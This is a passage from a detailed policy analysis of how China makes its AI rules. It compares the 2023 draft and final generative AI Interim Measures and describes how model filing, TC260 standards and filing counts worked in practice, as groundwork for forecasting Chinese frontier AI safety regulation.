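# Forecasting Chinese frontier AI safety regulation from how China makes its AI rules

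## What would count as frontier AI safety regulation in China, and who makes the rules?

Frontier AI safety regulation consists of state rules intended to prevent severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. China began to regulate AI early and in detail, but most of its rules deal with other matters, such as what a recommendation feed promotes, whether a synthetic video carries a label, and what a chatbot may write about Taiwan. It had no comprehensive AI law as of January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2025). Chinese agencies instead use narrower instruments, some binding and some not. Predicting how they will treat frontier models requires knowing what those instruments are, who writes them, and which dangers they cover.

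### Frontier risks and content risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. Policymakers outside China have tried to define it by the amount of computation used in training. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and a US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that such thresholds may become less useful because developers increasingly make models more capable in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before answering.

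The Chinese rules instead require providers to file with the regulator and assess security if their services have what DLA Piper translates as "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". That test covers a mediocre chatbot with a large audience, but probably not a much stronger model that a company keeps for its own staff.

Frontier risks are the severe harms that frontier models could cause, chiefly by helping someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or through loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Caputo also counts mass persuasion and disinformation among the targets of frontier regulation. It makes sense to leave those two out for China because the state already polices them as content, and including them would make almost any Chinese AI rule count as frontier regulation.

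Content risks are harms that lie in what a system writes or shows, such as forbidden political speech, fraud, pornography and defamation. The fullest official list is an annex to the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic requirements for generative AI services. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the standard in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The annex has 31 entries. Eight concern breaches of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion of state power to obscenity. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two cover inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

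The 31 listed risks do not explicitly include help with building a weapon or breaking into a network, or a system escaping its operators' control. A regulator might well interpret "endangering national security" broadly enough to cover a recipe for a nerve agent, but the required tests are based on the listed risks. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the others. At least 90 percent of the sampled output must be free of all 31 risks. Letting up to 10 percent fail is tolerable for slanted or offensive answers but would be absurd for instructions on making a pathogen, which suggests that the drafters had other dangers in mind.

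### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them. CSET chose "safety" for the standard just described, reasoning that the text mostly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. The Chinese drafters used "security" in their own English title, as does DLA Piper, so English readers can easily mistake one document for two. An earlier example is DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019), which uses "security" throughout, although its passage on the term's meaning mentions Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which most English readers would associate with safety.

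There is worse confusion about what "safety" covers. In December 2024 most of China's leading AI companies signed a pledge whose English version promised "AI safety and security", and some Western analysts took it as a sign that the companies agreed with American developers on catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes this. Ten of the 17 signatories it counts had also contributed to the new generative AI standards, so it argues that the pledge most likely put political security first. Its researcher also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two named none and praised government policy instead, while the third recommended some, with official framing.

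That experiment is good evidence of what Chinese developers must do to get a model approved, but weak evidence of whether they also worry about pathogens or runaway systems. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, report that "AI safety" in China largely meant content control until about 2022, and that a growing number of senior academics and experts close to the government have since called for action on catastrophic risks, including loss of human control. The term's meaning has broadened faster in speeches and pledges than in the tests a model must pass. A forecaster is better off relying on the risks named in a document's text than on the word *anquan* in its title.

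### The ladder of instruments

The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the order of the top three rungs below. The rungs beneath them are technical and policy documents.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Example | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, with an AI clause since January 2026 | Up to criminal punishment |
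| State Council regulation | State Council, by an order that the Premier signs | Tax reporting by internet platforms (2025) | Administrative penalties, but no new crimes and no detention |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries or agencies | Interim Measures for generative AI (2023) | Warnings, fines or suspension, largely under higher laws |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Labelling of AI-generated content (2025) | Compliance is compulsory; penalties come through the laws and rules behind it |
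| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | GB/T 45654-2025 | None directly, unless a regulator relies on it |
| Guideline | Agencies, or committees under them | Guiding opinions on algorithms (2021) | None directly |
| Framework | Expert or standards bodies | Safety Governance Framework (2024 onward) | None |

The Legislation Law limits who can make certain frontier AI rules. Only a law can create a crime or deprive someone of liberty, and the legislature may not delegate that power, even to the State Council. A plan to jail developers for reckless training would therefore have to go through the National People's Congress. Ministries also may not use departmental rules to add to anyone's obligations without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. An agency would need such a basis to make developers test for biological risks. The AI clause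 in the amended Cybersecurity Law, which commits the state to stronger risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight, may provide one. DLA Piper thinks the clause could lead to further AI rules.

A rule's legal rank does not always determine its practical force. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms bind every provider they cover, but Singer and Sheehan judge many of the provisions too vague to enforce, including the duty to "actively transmit positive energy". GB/T 45654-2025 is formally voluntary, but it supports filing, the registration of an algorithm or model with the internet regulator, which in practice works as approval for public release. A company that disregards the standard may therefore be unable to release its product. However, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements in such a competitive industry, where developers replace their models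 so quickly.

### The agencies

China has no single AI regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has mattered most so far. Its main job is controlling online content. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes the CAC as the hub of the early AI rules. It raised its concerns with the Communist Party's Central Committee, drafted the rules once the Committee had approved the subject, and then brought in other ministries to co-sign the final texts. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes the technical standards that support the CAC's rules. Companies take part directly in this work, and Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek are all among the drafting organisations of GB/T 45654-2025.

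The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology industry and supervises an influential think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. It co-signed the rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and other synthetic media. The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research and development. It took the lead on AI after the 2017 national plan and has issued ethical principles through its expert committees, but it signed neither of those two sets of rules. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, gained influence when economic growth became the main concern. It is listed second among the seven signatories of the Interim Measures, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a measure of bureaucratic influence, with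 consequences for budgets and careers.

The State Council, China's cabinet, is above the ministries. It issues its own regulations and settles conflicts between departmental rules. The National People's Congress is the legislature. By default, a bill is reviewed at three separate sessions, which typically takes six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer, a publication on Chinese lawmaking. That period starts when the bill reaches the legislature, and years of drafting can come before it.

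The CAC's lead is not secure on frontier questions. In 2023, Sheehan doubted that it could keep its position once regulation moved from online content to matters such as frontier research. A rule on biological misuse or model training would give the science and industry ministries, and probably the security services, a stronger claim to draft it.

### How a departmental rule is made

Most of China's binding AI rules are departmental rules. The State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017), which revised the regulations on rulemaking, sets out the procedure for making them. A unit inside the ministry applies to start a project and must explain why the rule is necessary and what it would do. The ministry's legal office assesses the application and draws up an annual plan, which the ministry can change as needed.

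Drafting comes next. The drafters may bring in outside experts, and they must consult other ministries whose work the rule affects. Unless the matter is secret, they publish a draft for comment, generally for at least 30 days. The legal office then reviews the text and tries to get the agencies to agree. It can shelve the draft or send it back if the rule is premature, or if the drafters have not properly consulted an agency that contests the main provisions. A ministerial meeting decides whether to adopt the rule. If approved, the minister signs it, and it normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, though rules that affect national security may take effect immediately.

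When a subject falls within the powers of several ministries, they must either issue a rule jointly, with every minister's signature, or leave the matter to a State Council regulation. A rule that one of them issues alone is void. Frontier AI clearly falls within the powers of several ministries, so a rule on it from the CAC alone would be legally fragile. In a joint rule, the drafters have to address the objections of each additional signatory. Ministries must also report rules on major economic and social matters to the Party committee at their level.

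Outsiders see little of this. In *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (The Regulatory Review, 2018), the legal scholar Jamie Horsley welcomed the comment period but regretted that agencies don't have to publish the comments or explain how they handled them. An analyst usually has only the draft and the final rule, and must infer from the differences who won which argument.

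Rulemaking also continues after a rule takes effect. The Interim Measures entered into force in August 2023. TC260 published a technical document with detailed requirements in February 2024 and a draft national standard followed in May, but the final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Companies therefore had to comply with the measures for more than two years before the national standard for meeting them was in force.

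A State Council regulation takes a similar path, except that the Ministry of Justice reviews it and the Premier signs it. Since July 2026, a revised procedure has sped up regulations that are urgently needed, narrow in scope and free of major disagreement, according to a justice ministry official quoted in the *People's Daily* (Zhang 2026). A serious accident might make a regulation urgent enough to qualify, but a dispute between ministries over who supervises the developers would rule out the faster procedure.

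### What a forecast has to specify

A usable forecast of Chinese frontier AI regulation names the instrument and, separately, its binding force. Nobody could score "China will regulate frontier AI by 2028", because an optimist would count the next edition of a framework, while a sceptic would accept only a statute. Binding force needs its own entry because a recommended standard that the CAC relies on for filing can constrain a company more than a vague article in a rule.

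The forecast must also name the activity covered. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in China. They largely don't cover models that are still in training or that a company uses only internally, and a system could slip out of control at either stage. A requirement to test models before public release would be frontier regulation, but it wouldn't address loss of control at those earlier stages. The forecast must name the risk as well, because a regulator can later interpret a general phrase about national security however it needs to. It must also tie its date to a particular event, such as the draft for comment, the final text, entry into force or the supporting standard. For the generative AI rules, the draft and the supporting standard were about two and a half years apart.

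A properly specified forecast might be that by the end of 2028, the CAC and at least one other ministry will issue a departmental rule that requires developers to test whether their most capable models could help with biological weapons before releasing them to the public. A new framework describing the same danger would not fulfill this forecast, nor would a draft rule still out for comment at the end of 2028.

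## What changed between the 2023 draft and the final generative AI rules?

The CAC published its draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, 132 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and took comments until 10 May. Its leadership approved a revised text on 23 May, and six other agencies agreed to it. The Interim Measures, dated 10 July, were published on 13 July. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called the three-month turnaround unusually quick.

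The revision was also unusually extensive. *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance* (Brussee, 2026) measured how much wording 25 CAC drafts shared with their final versions, and only one had changed more than the generative AI draft. Most of the changes helped companies, but a few hurt them, and some of the apparent concessions look smaller given the laws that stayed in force throughout.

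### The two texts side by side

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft's 21 articles in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces an English version of the final text's 24 articles by the website China Law Translate in its entry *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

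| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: developing and using generative AI products to serve the public (English versions differ) | Art. 2: public services only, with an express exemption for research and internal use | Looser, or at least clearer |
| Accuracy of output | Art. 4: output must be "true and accurate" | Art. 4: "effective measures" to make output more accurate and reliable | Looser |
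| Training data | Art. 7: providers ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Art. 7: providers take "effective measures" to improve them | Looser |
| Security assessment and filing | Art. 6: every public service, before launch | Art. 17: services able to sway opinion or mobilise people | Looser |
| Forbidden output | Art. 15: filter it, and prevent repeats within three months | Art. 14: stop, remove and correct it promptly, and report it to the authorities | Mixed |
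| Misuse by users | Art. 19: suspend or end service for illegal or unethical use | Art. 14: graded response to illegal use; keep records and report | Mixed |
| User profiling | Art. 11: banned | No ban; Art. 11 forbids collecting unnecessary personal information | Mostly looser |
| Real-name checks | Art. 9: required, citing the Cybersecurity Law | No clause | Looser on paper |
| Overuse and addiction | Art. 10: protect all users | Art. 10: protect minors | Looser |
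| Information for regulators | Art. 17: supply descriptions of data, labelling and algorithms | Art. 19: explain these to inspectors and give technical and data support | Stricter |
| Foreign services | No specific clause | Art. 20: the CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against them | Stricter for foreign firms |
| Promotion of AI | Art. 3: one sentence | Arts. 3, 5 and 6 | Supportive, but creates no entitlement |
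| Penalties where other laws are silent | Art. 20: warnings, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: warnings, then suspension | Looser |
| Issuing agencies | CAC | CAC and six others | More regulators to deal with |

### Scope and the research exemption

English readers may think the draft covered more than it did. In the translation by Huang and colleagues, Article 2 applies to the research, development and use of generative AI products as well as the provision of services to the public, which would have put every AI laboratory in the country under the rules. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, call this translation misleading. They read the article as applying only where there is a service to the public, and the law firm Han Kun read it the same way in a commentary on the draft. The Chinese sentence supports this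 reading, since it most naturally describes people who develop or use these products to serve the mainland public.

The final Article 2 covers the use of generative AI to provide content-generating services to the public in mainland China. A new paragraph exempts industry associations, companies, educational and research institutions, public cultural bodies and professional organisations if they "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" but "have not provided" such services to the public.

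The exemption depends entirely on who receives the service. It has no ceiling on computing power or capability, and no safety conditions. But once a company launches a public service, the rules also apply to the model's earlier development. Article 7 governs how the company handled the training data, and Article 8 governs how its staff labelled the data.

In *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), Han Kun lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) credit the change to public comments. They expect it to cut the compliance burden of developing models considerably and to reassure companies that want to use generative AI in their own offices. Brussee goes further and says that excluding whole categories of AI overturned a core principle. That seems too strong if the draft already applied only to public services. The new paragraph was still useful because it spared companies from having to argue that point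 with the CAC.

It remains unclear how far the Measures cover sales from one business to another. Article 22 counts a company as a provider even if it offers its model only through a programming interface. Sun and Zeng's follow-up on the final text, *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, cites an expert opinion on the CAC's own WeChat account that supports internal use and the supply of the technology between organisations. The Measures therefore probably don't cover a bank that licenses a model for its staff, but they probably do cover a developer whose model powers someone else's public app.

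### From guaranteed results to "effective measures"

The draft's most impractical requirement was that generated content be true and accurate, a standard no language model at the time could meet. Brussee cites the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's example of a drawing of a dragon, which is false as zoology but true as folklore, so nobody can judge its accuracy without knowing how someone will use it. The draft required a similar guarantee for training data, most of which developers collect from the open internet.

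In both places the final text requires "effective measures" to improve quality. Sun and Zeng describe this as a move from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. One false answer was enough to prove a breach under the draft, but under the final text a regulator has to show that the company's precautions were inadequate. This protects companies a good deal, although the regulator has a large say in what counts as effective. *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, suggests that the remaining vagueness may be deliberate.

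The copyright clause changed less. The draft prohibited training data that contained infringing material, whereas the final text prohibits infringing other people's lawful rights. The new wording gives developers some room to argue that training on a copyrighted book doesn't infringe any rights. The same article now also requires developers to use foundation models from lawful sources, which affects companies that build on someone else's model.

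The final rules dropped the three-month deadline for fixing a model but kept the duty to fix it. Under the draft, a provider that learned of non-compliant output would have had to filter it and, within three months, prevent a repeat through retraining or similar methods. The final Article 14 requires providers to stop and remove illegal content promptly, correct the problem with measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. The reporting duty is new. The final article also covers only illegal content, whereas the draft covered any output that breached the Measures, including a harmless factual mistake. Article 14 is easy to misread as a simple takedown rule, and Sun and Zeng's summary leaves out the retraining.

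Li Aijun, one of the experts in Huanqiu's newspaper column *财经三人谈* (2023), compares Article 14 to a safe harbour, under which a company that responds properly escapes liability. That may be a fair guess about enforcement, but Article 14 contains no exemption from liability, and Article 9 still makes providers responsible as producers of the content.

### Assessments, names and profiles

The draft required a security assessment and an algorithm filing before the launch of any public generative AI service. The final Article 17 limits both to services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, add that the article no longer explicitly requires companies to complete these steps before launch. The narrower scope could exempt a photo-retouching tool, but it does little for the maker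 of a popular general chatbot, because it is hard to argue that such a chatbot can't influence opinion. Even without the explicit pre-launch requirement, filing soon came to work as approval for release.

Jia and Wang also infer from the missing real-name clause that people could now apparently use these services anonymously. This is doubtful, because the draft clause only told providers to check identities as the Cybersecurity Law required, and that law remained in force. Under Article 9 of the final text, providers must also meet their "online information security obligations", which Sun and Zeng trace to the same law. Deleting the clause removed a separate basis for punishing a company under the Measures. It may also have removed a requirement to check identities on services that the Cybersecurity Law doesn't cover.

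Removing the profiling ban was a bigger loss for users. The draft prohibited providers from profiling users based on what they typed and how they used a service. It also prohibited providers from sharing users' inputs with others unless a law provided otherwise. The final text drops the first prohibition and limits the second to illegal sharing. This lets companies personalise a chatbot, which the draft would have made very difficult. They must still follow the Personal Information Protection Law, and Article 11 now forbids them to collect unnecessary personal information.

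### What grew stricter

The final rules kept the draft's political content rules and expanded some of them. Article 4 now also bans content that harms the nation's image or national security and interests, and it applies to people who use the services as well as to providers. But the drafters deleted a catch-all about content that might disturb economic or social order. Article 4 of the draft already had nearly the same list of forbidden grounds of discrimination as the final rules, and the main addition was health. Jia and Wang also count the longer list as a new burden, but they compare it with the wrong article of the draft.

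Inspectors gained some power in the final rules. The draft had required providers to give the authorities, on request, information that might affect users' trust or choices, including descriptions of training data and basic algorithms. Article 19 of the final text instead requires providers to cooperate with inspections. In the translation quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), they must "explain" the source, scale and type of the data, the labelling rules and how the algorithms work. They must also give "necessary" support, and the Chinese text expressly lists data as one kind of support. An inspector could use this to demand the training data themselves, but the article does not automatically require companies to hand over their data and algorithms, as Sun and Zeng take it to. It also requires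 inspectors to protect commercial secrets, which the draft did not.

The draft probably already covered foreign services. Han Kun's lawyers thought it applied to any provider serving customers in China, wherever it was based. Article 20 of the final rules added a power for the CAC to notify other bodies to take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks Chinese rules, which in practice means blocking it. Sun and Zeng connect the article to people evading access limits, for example by buying ChatGPT logins on the shopping site Taobao, and note that the Cybersecurity Law contains a similar power. The final rules also require foreign investors in generative AI services to follow the rules on foreign investment.

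Articles 3, 5 and 6 contain most of the new language on innovation. They commit the state to giving development and security equal weight, to "tolerant and cautious" regulation, and to promoting shared computing resources and public training data. The draft already had a sentence supporting innovation, which included a preference for secure and reliable software and computing resources. The final version added chips to that list and dropped the word "prioritised". These articles give companies no enforceable rights, but officials responsible for promoting the industry can cite them when the CAC wants to be strict.

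### Did the penalties become lighter?

The revision removed every reference to fines and to terminating a service. Sun and Zeng conclude from this that it relaxed penalties, but that conclusion is misleading about what a company could lose.

Both texts have two tiers of penalties. If the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law or another law already punishes the conduct, regulators apply that law, including its fines. The final version adds the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to the list. The penalties in the Measures apply only when none of those laws covers the conduct. The draft's fine was in this second tier, and regulators could impose it only if a company refused to make corrections or the circumstances were grave.

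The maximum fine of 100,000 yuan was worth about $14,000, while the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover for grave breaches. Chambers' *A Quick Glance at China's First Regulatory Endeavour on Generative AI* describes the great majority of the generative AI provisions as existing requirements applied to a new technology, and finds few substantial new duties compared with the 2022 rules on algorithms and synthetic media.

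The final rules did relax the penalties for duties that no other law backs, such as taking measures to make answers more accurate. A company that neglects one of these duties now faces warnings and, at worst, a suspended service, but no fine. The CAC dropped a fine that would hardly have affected a large technology company but kept suspension, which would cost the operator of a busy chatbot far more than 100,000 yuan.

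### From one agency to seven

The draft went out under the CAC's name alone. The final text has six more signatories: the NDRC, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security. Sun and Zeng see this as a sign that the CAC had become less prominent.

The signatures alone don't prove that, since ministries normally co-sign rules on a subject they share. Other ministries may well have commented on the April draft before it was public.

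The wording is better evidence. The draft mentions the cyberspace authorities in five of its 21 articles, where they receive assessments, set further data requirements, request information, take complaints and impose penalties. The final text mentions them in only two of 24. Elsewhere it refers to the "relevant departments in charge", and Article 16 divides supervision among a list of agencies and invites them to write rules for their own sectors. The CAC kept first place in that list and sole responsibility for initiating action against foreign services, but it had to share its other powers, at least on paper.

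### What companies and scholars asked for

The CAC accepts comments by email, by post and through a Ministry of Justice website, but according to Brussee it publishes none of them. The clearest public list of objections is the commentary that Han Kun published on 11 May, the day after the consultation closed: Duan, Cai and Zou (2023), in *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They doubted that

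- a provider should answer for every output, since users can find ways to extract illegal content;
- models could be truthful, given that they hallucinate, or produce confident nonsense;
- engineers could trace the origin of a bad answer and retrain the model to prevent a repeat within three months;
- developers could avoid all copyrighted material, or guarantee that training data were accurate and objective.

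The CAC made concessions on accuracy, the deadline and training data quality. It kept the producer's responsibility and changed the copyright clause only slightly.

According to Sun and Zeng, seven scholars in China also proposed limiting the security assessment to services that can actually influence opinion or mobilise people, which is close to what Article 17 now does. Brussee cites critical articles that recommended a gentler approach to avoid holding back the technology. Their authors also sent them to the CAC. On 9 May, while the consultation was still open, the state newspaper China Daily (2023) warned that the industry would probably bear heavy transaction and social costs.

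The big companies' positions are harder to establish, because Sun and Zeng don't say which company asked for which change. They name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk among those whose input appears to have shaped the text, along with research institutes attached to the MIIT and other authorities. They also report that industry doubted whether anyone could verify data from the open internet or data generated by other AI systems.

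### Why did the CAC change so much?

Industry comment is the best explanation for the technical concessions. The objections are specific, they came before the final text, and the changes match several of them closely. But the match doesn't prove influence, because the CAC's own engineers could have noticed that a language model can't guarantee that its output is true. Industry comment also doesn't explain the whole revision, since no known commenter asked for a duty to report illegal content or for action against foreign services.

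Bargaining between agencies could explain a different group of changes: the division of supervision in Article 16, the promotion of chips and computing power in Article 6, and the new reference to the science and technology law. These are concerns of the NDRC and the science and industry ministries. Brussee's figures offer some support, since rules with more issuing agencies tended to change more across the 25 pairs of texts. The correlation between the number of issuers and the similarity of the two texts is modest, at −0.25 or −0.38 depending on the measure. It is much stronger only when one document is excluded, a 2022 cybersecurity rule that 13 agencies issued almost unchanged. The influence might also run the other way, with ministries joining because the text had expanded into their fields.

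These two explanations are difficult to separate because the same people were often involved in both. The MIIT's think tank had recently introduced standards for evaluating generative AI, which more than 40 organisations, including Baidu and SenseTime, had helped draft. An objection from Baidu could reach the CAC as a public comment, a ministry's position, or both.

A weak economy would explain the direction of the revision better than its details. China's recovery from Covid restrictions was faltering in the spring of 2023, and the leadership wanted private technology companies to invest again. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body after its Standing Committee, met to discuss the economy on 28 April, 17 days after the draft appeared and 12 days before comments closed. The official question-and-answer sheet on the Interim Measures quotes Xi Jinping's instruction from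 a Politburo meeting to value the development of general AI, build an environment for innovation and pay attention to preventing risks. It gives this as the first reason for the Measures and doesn't mention the public consultation.

Chinese officials routinely cite Xi, so the quotation proves little by itself. The timing is more persuasive, because the agency was revising a strict draft in May 2023, just after learning that its leaders wanted more AI. Brussee instead emphasises rivalry with the United States and suggests that companies could have presented slower development as itself a security risk. Either motive would have favoured a softer text, but neither explains why the final rules dropped the profiling ban and kept the producer's responsibility.

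Premier Li Qiang's meeting with internet companies probably came too late to affect the revision, although observers connected the two. Jia and Wang note that he met the companies on 12 July, the day before publication. The order printed in the State Council gazette is dated 10 July and records that the CAC approved the rules on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed. If the CAC approved roughly the final text in May, it must have settled most of the revision very quickly, perhaps while comments were still arriving. If the other ministries rewrote the text over the next seven weeks, bargaining explains more of the revision. Outsiders can't tell which happened because the CAC published no version from May.

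The remaining possibility is that the CAC deliberately published a draft it meant to cut back. This would explain why the draft contained clauses nobody could obey, and why the CAC dropped them so quickly. But Brussee's data suggest that the CAC does not usually do this. On subjects where it has strong preferences, such as censorship, the median draft and final text share 78 percent of their combined distinct words, and even on the least sensitive subjects they share 53 percent. According to Brussee, none of the ten specialists who contributed to DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum held that April, explicitly raised the possibility of a major overhaul.

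Haste is a simpler explanation for the same clauses. The CAC wrote the draft in little more than four months and largely carried over its rules for online content to a technology that works differently. It may have expected to correct the draft without planning which parts to give up. The addition of "interim" to the final title fits this explanation. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures* (2023) reads the word as a hint of further updates. Library of Congress' *China* (2023) describes the final title as "still" containing the word, but the draft's Chinese title doesn't have it.

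The most plausible account combines several of these causes. The rushed draft contained requirements that companies could not meet, critics pointed them out, and the leadership's worries about growth and competition made the CAC willing to listen. The other ministries then probably secured their own articles. The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good, but the evidence for how much each cause contributed is poor. Brussee cautions that 25 documents can't establish the direction or strength of any causal effect, and that closed-door talks may have continued throughout the comment period.

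### One company under both texts

Suppose a company in Hangzhou runs two systems. Its researchers use a large model to write code and plan experiments, and nobody outside the company can use it. A smaller model powers a free chatbot with ten million users.

Under the draft, the company would have needed legal advice on whether the rules covered its research model. Sun and Zeng read Article 2 as excluding the model because it did not serve the public. On the broader reading, the company might have counted as a provider to its own staff and had to guarantee the training data and check its employees' identities. Either way, the security assessment would not have applied, since Article 6 covered only services to the public. The final text plainly exempts the research model.

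Both texts cover the chatbot. The draft would have required the company to submit a security assessment, file its algorithm and set up real-name checks before launch. Under the final text, the company would almost certainly still need the assessment and the filing, because a chatbot with that many users can influence public opinion. It could now build profiles of its users, within the limits of the Personal Information Protection Law.

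If the chatbot says that the Wuhan Yangtze River Bridge opened in 1968, when it opened in 1957, the company has breached the draft's accuracy requirement. Once a user reports the error, the company has three months to prevent a repeat. If it refuses to correct the problem, it risks suspension or termination and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. Under the final text, the mistake is not illegal content and triggers no deadline. At most, a regulator could treat many such mistakes as evidence that the company's measures were not effective.

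If the chatbot instead produces a call for separatism, the output violates both the draft and the final rules. The final rules do not give the company three months to retrain the model. It must stop the output promptly, correct the model and report the incident, and authorities may still punish it under other laws.

Finally, the company decides to run the chatbot on the large research model. Articles 7 and 8 now apply to that model's training data and to how staff labelled it, and inspectors can ask the company to explain both. The Measures would most likely still not cover the researchers' own use of the model, however capable the model was, because Article 2 covers only services to the public.

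## How were the generative AI rules applied once in force?

Launching a chatbot in China was not easy even under the looser text of July 2023, because officials used filing to decide which services could reach the public. TC260, the standards committee, wrote the technical tests for filing after the rules took effect.

### How a company releases a chatbot

If the Hangzhou company's free chatbot only calls a model that another company has already filed, the company registers it with the local cyberspace office. If the chatbot runs on the company's own model, the company needs a full filing with the national CAC, as well as the older and simpler algorithm filing. McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024), in *Regulating AI in China*, consider the test of public influence so broad that most providers of recommendation algorithms register voluntarily.

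Before applying, the company tests its service against TC260's Basic Security Requirements, a technical document finished in February 2024 and translated by CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The company can do this itself or hire an assessor. It marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches evidence. An in-house report needs the signatures of the legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person who checked its legality, although the legal representative may sign in two of these capacities. A company that fails a provision can still proceed by showing that another measure works equally well or by setting out how it will comply later.

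A company applies through its local cyberspace office and completes the filing with the national CAC. In between, officials test the model themselves, in several rounds, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. The separate algorithm filing, by contrast, is largely a formality. The interviews date from April to June 2024, and ChinaTalk warns that its sources sometimes contradicted each other because the procedure was poorly formalised and kept changing. According to a later ChinaTalk article, *China’s AI Landscape*, the process usually takes two to five months.

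McLellan and colleagues compare the system to licensing, because regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied that a model is safe. App stores do much of the enforcement. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps. In its notice to developers, which the law firm Han Kun quotes, the store cited the earlier rules on synthetic media and said the apps lacked the necessary licences.

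Once the chatbot is live, the company must display the model's name and filing number. Under TC260's document, the company should also update its list of forbidden keywords weekly and its test questions monthly, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and repeat the safety assessment in-house after an important model update.

For frontier risks, the weak point is model updates. The official lists track families of models, and ChinaTalk found that DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 share a single "DeepSeek" entry. A company can therefore replace a cleared model with a far more capable one without the change appearing in the public record.

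### How many services have filed?

| Date | Services filed, cumulative | Apps registered locally, cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | not available |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

All of these figures come from the CAC. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the total for 2024 and the 238 filings added that year, which leaves 64 for 2023. The 2025 figures are in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and those for June 2026 are in Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest are in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), which also gives the additions needed to calculate the August totals.

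Companies filed 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Filing may have become easier, or more companies may be applying. The announcements count only completed filings, so outsiders can't calculate a rejection rate. Developers often release new versions, but in September and October 2026 the CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing, compared with 133 new filings. This fits ChinaTalk's point about updates.

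Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* gives a much larger count of 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies by April 2025. These are almost certainly entries in the algorithm registry, which is easier to enter, rather than models that officials had tested.

### How vague clauses became numbers

The Interim Measures use vague phrases, such as "effective measures", that a company can't test a model against. TC260 turned these clauses into a list of 31 risks, with minimum numbers of test questions and keywords. The committee published a draft in October 2023 and the final technical document in February 2024. In April 2025 the standards authorities issued a revised version as the national standard GB/T 45654-2025.

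| Group | Listed risks | Test questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
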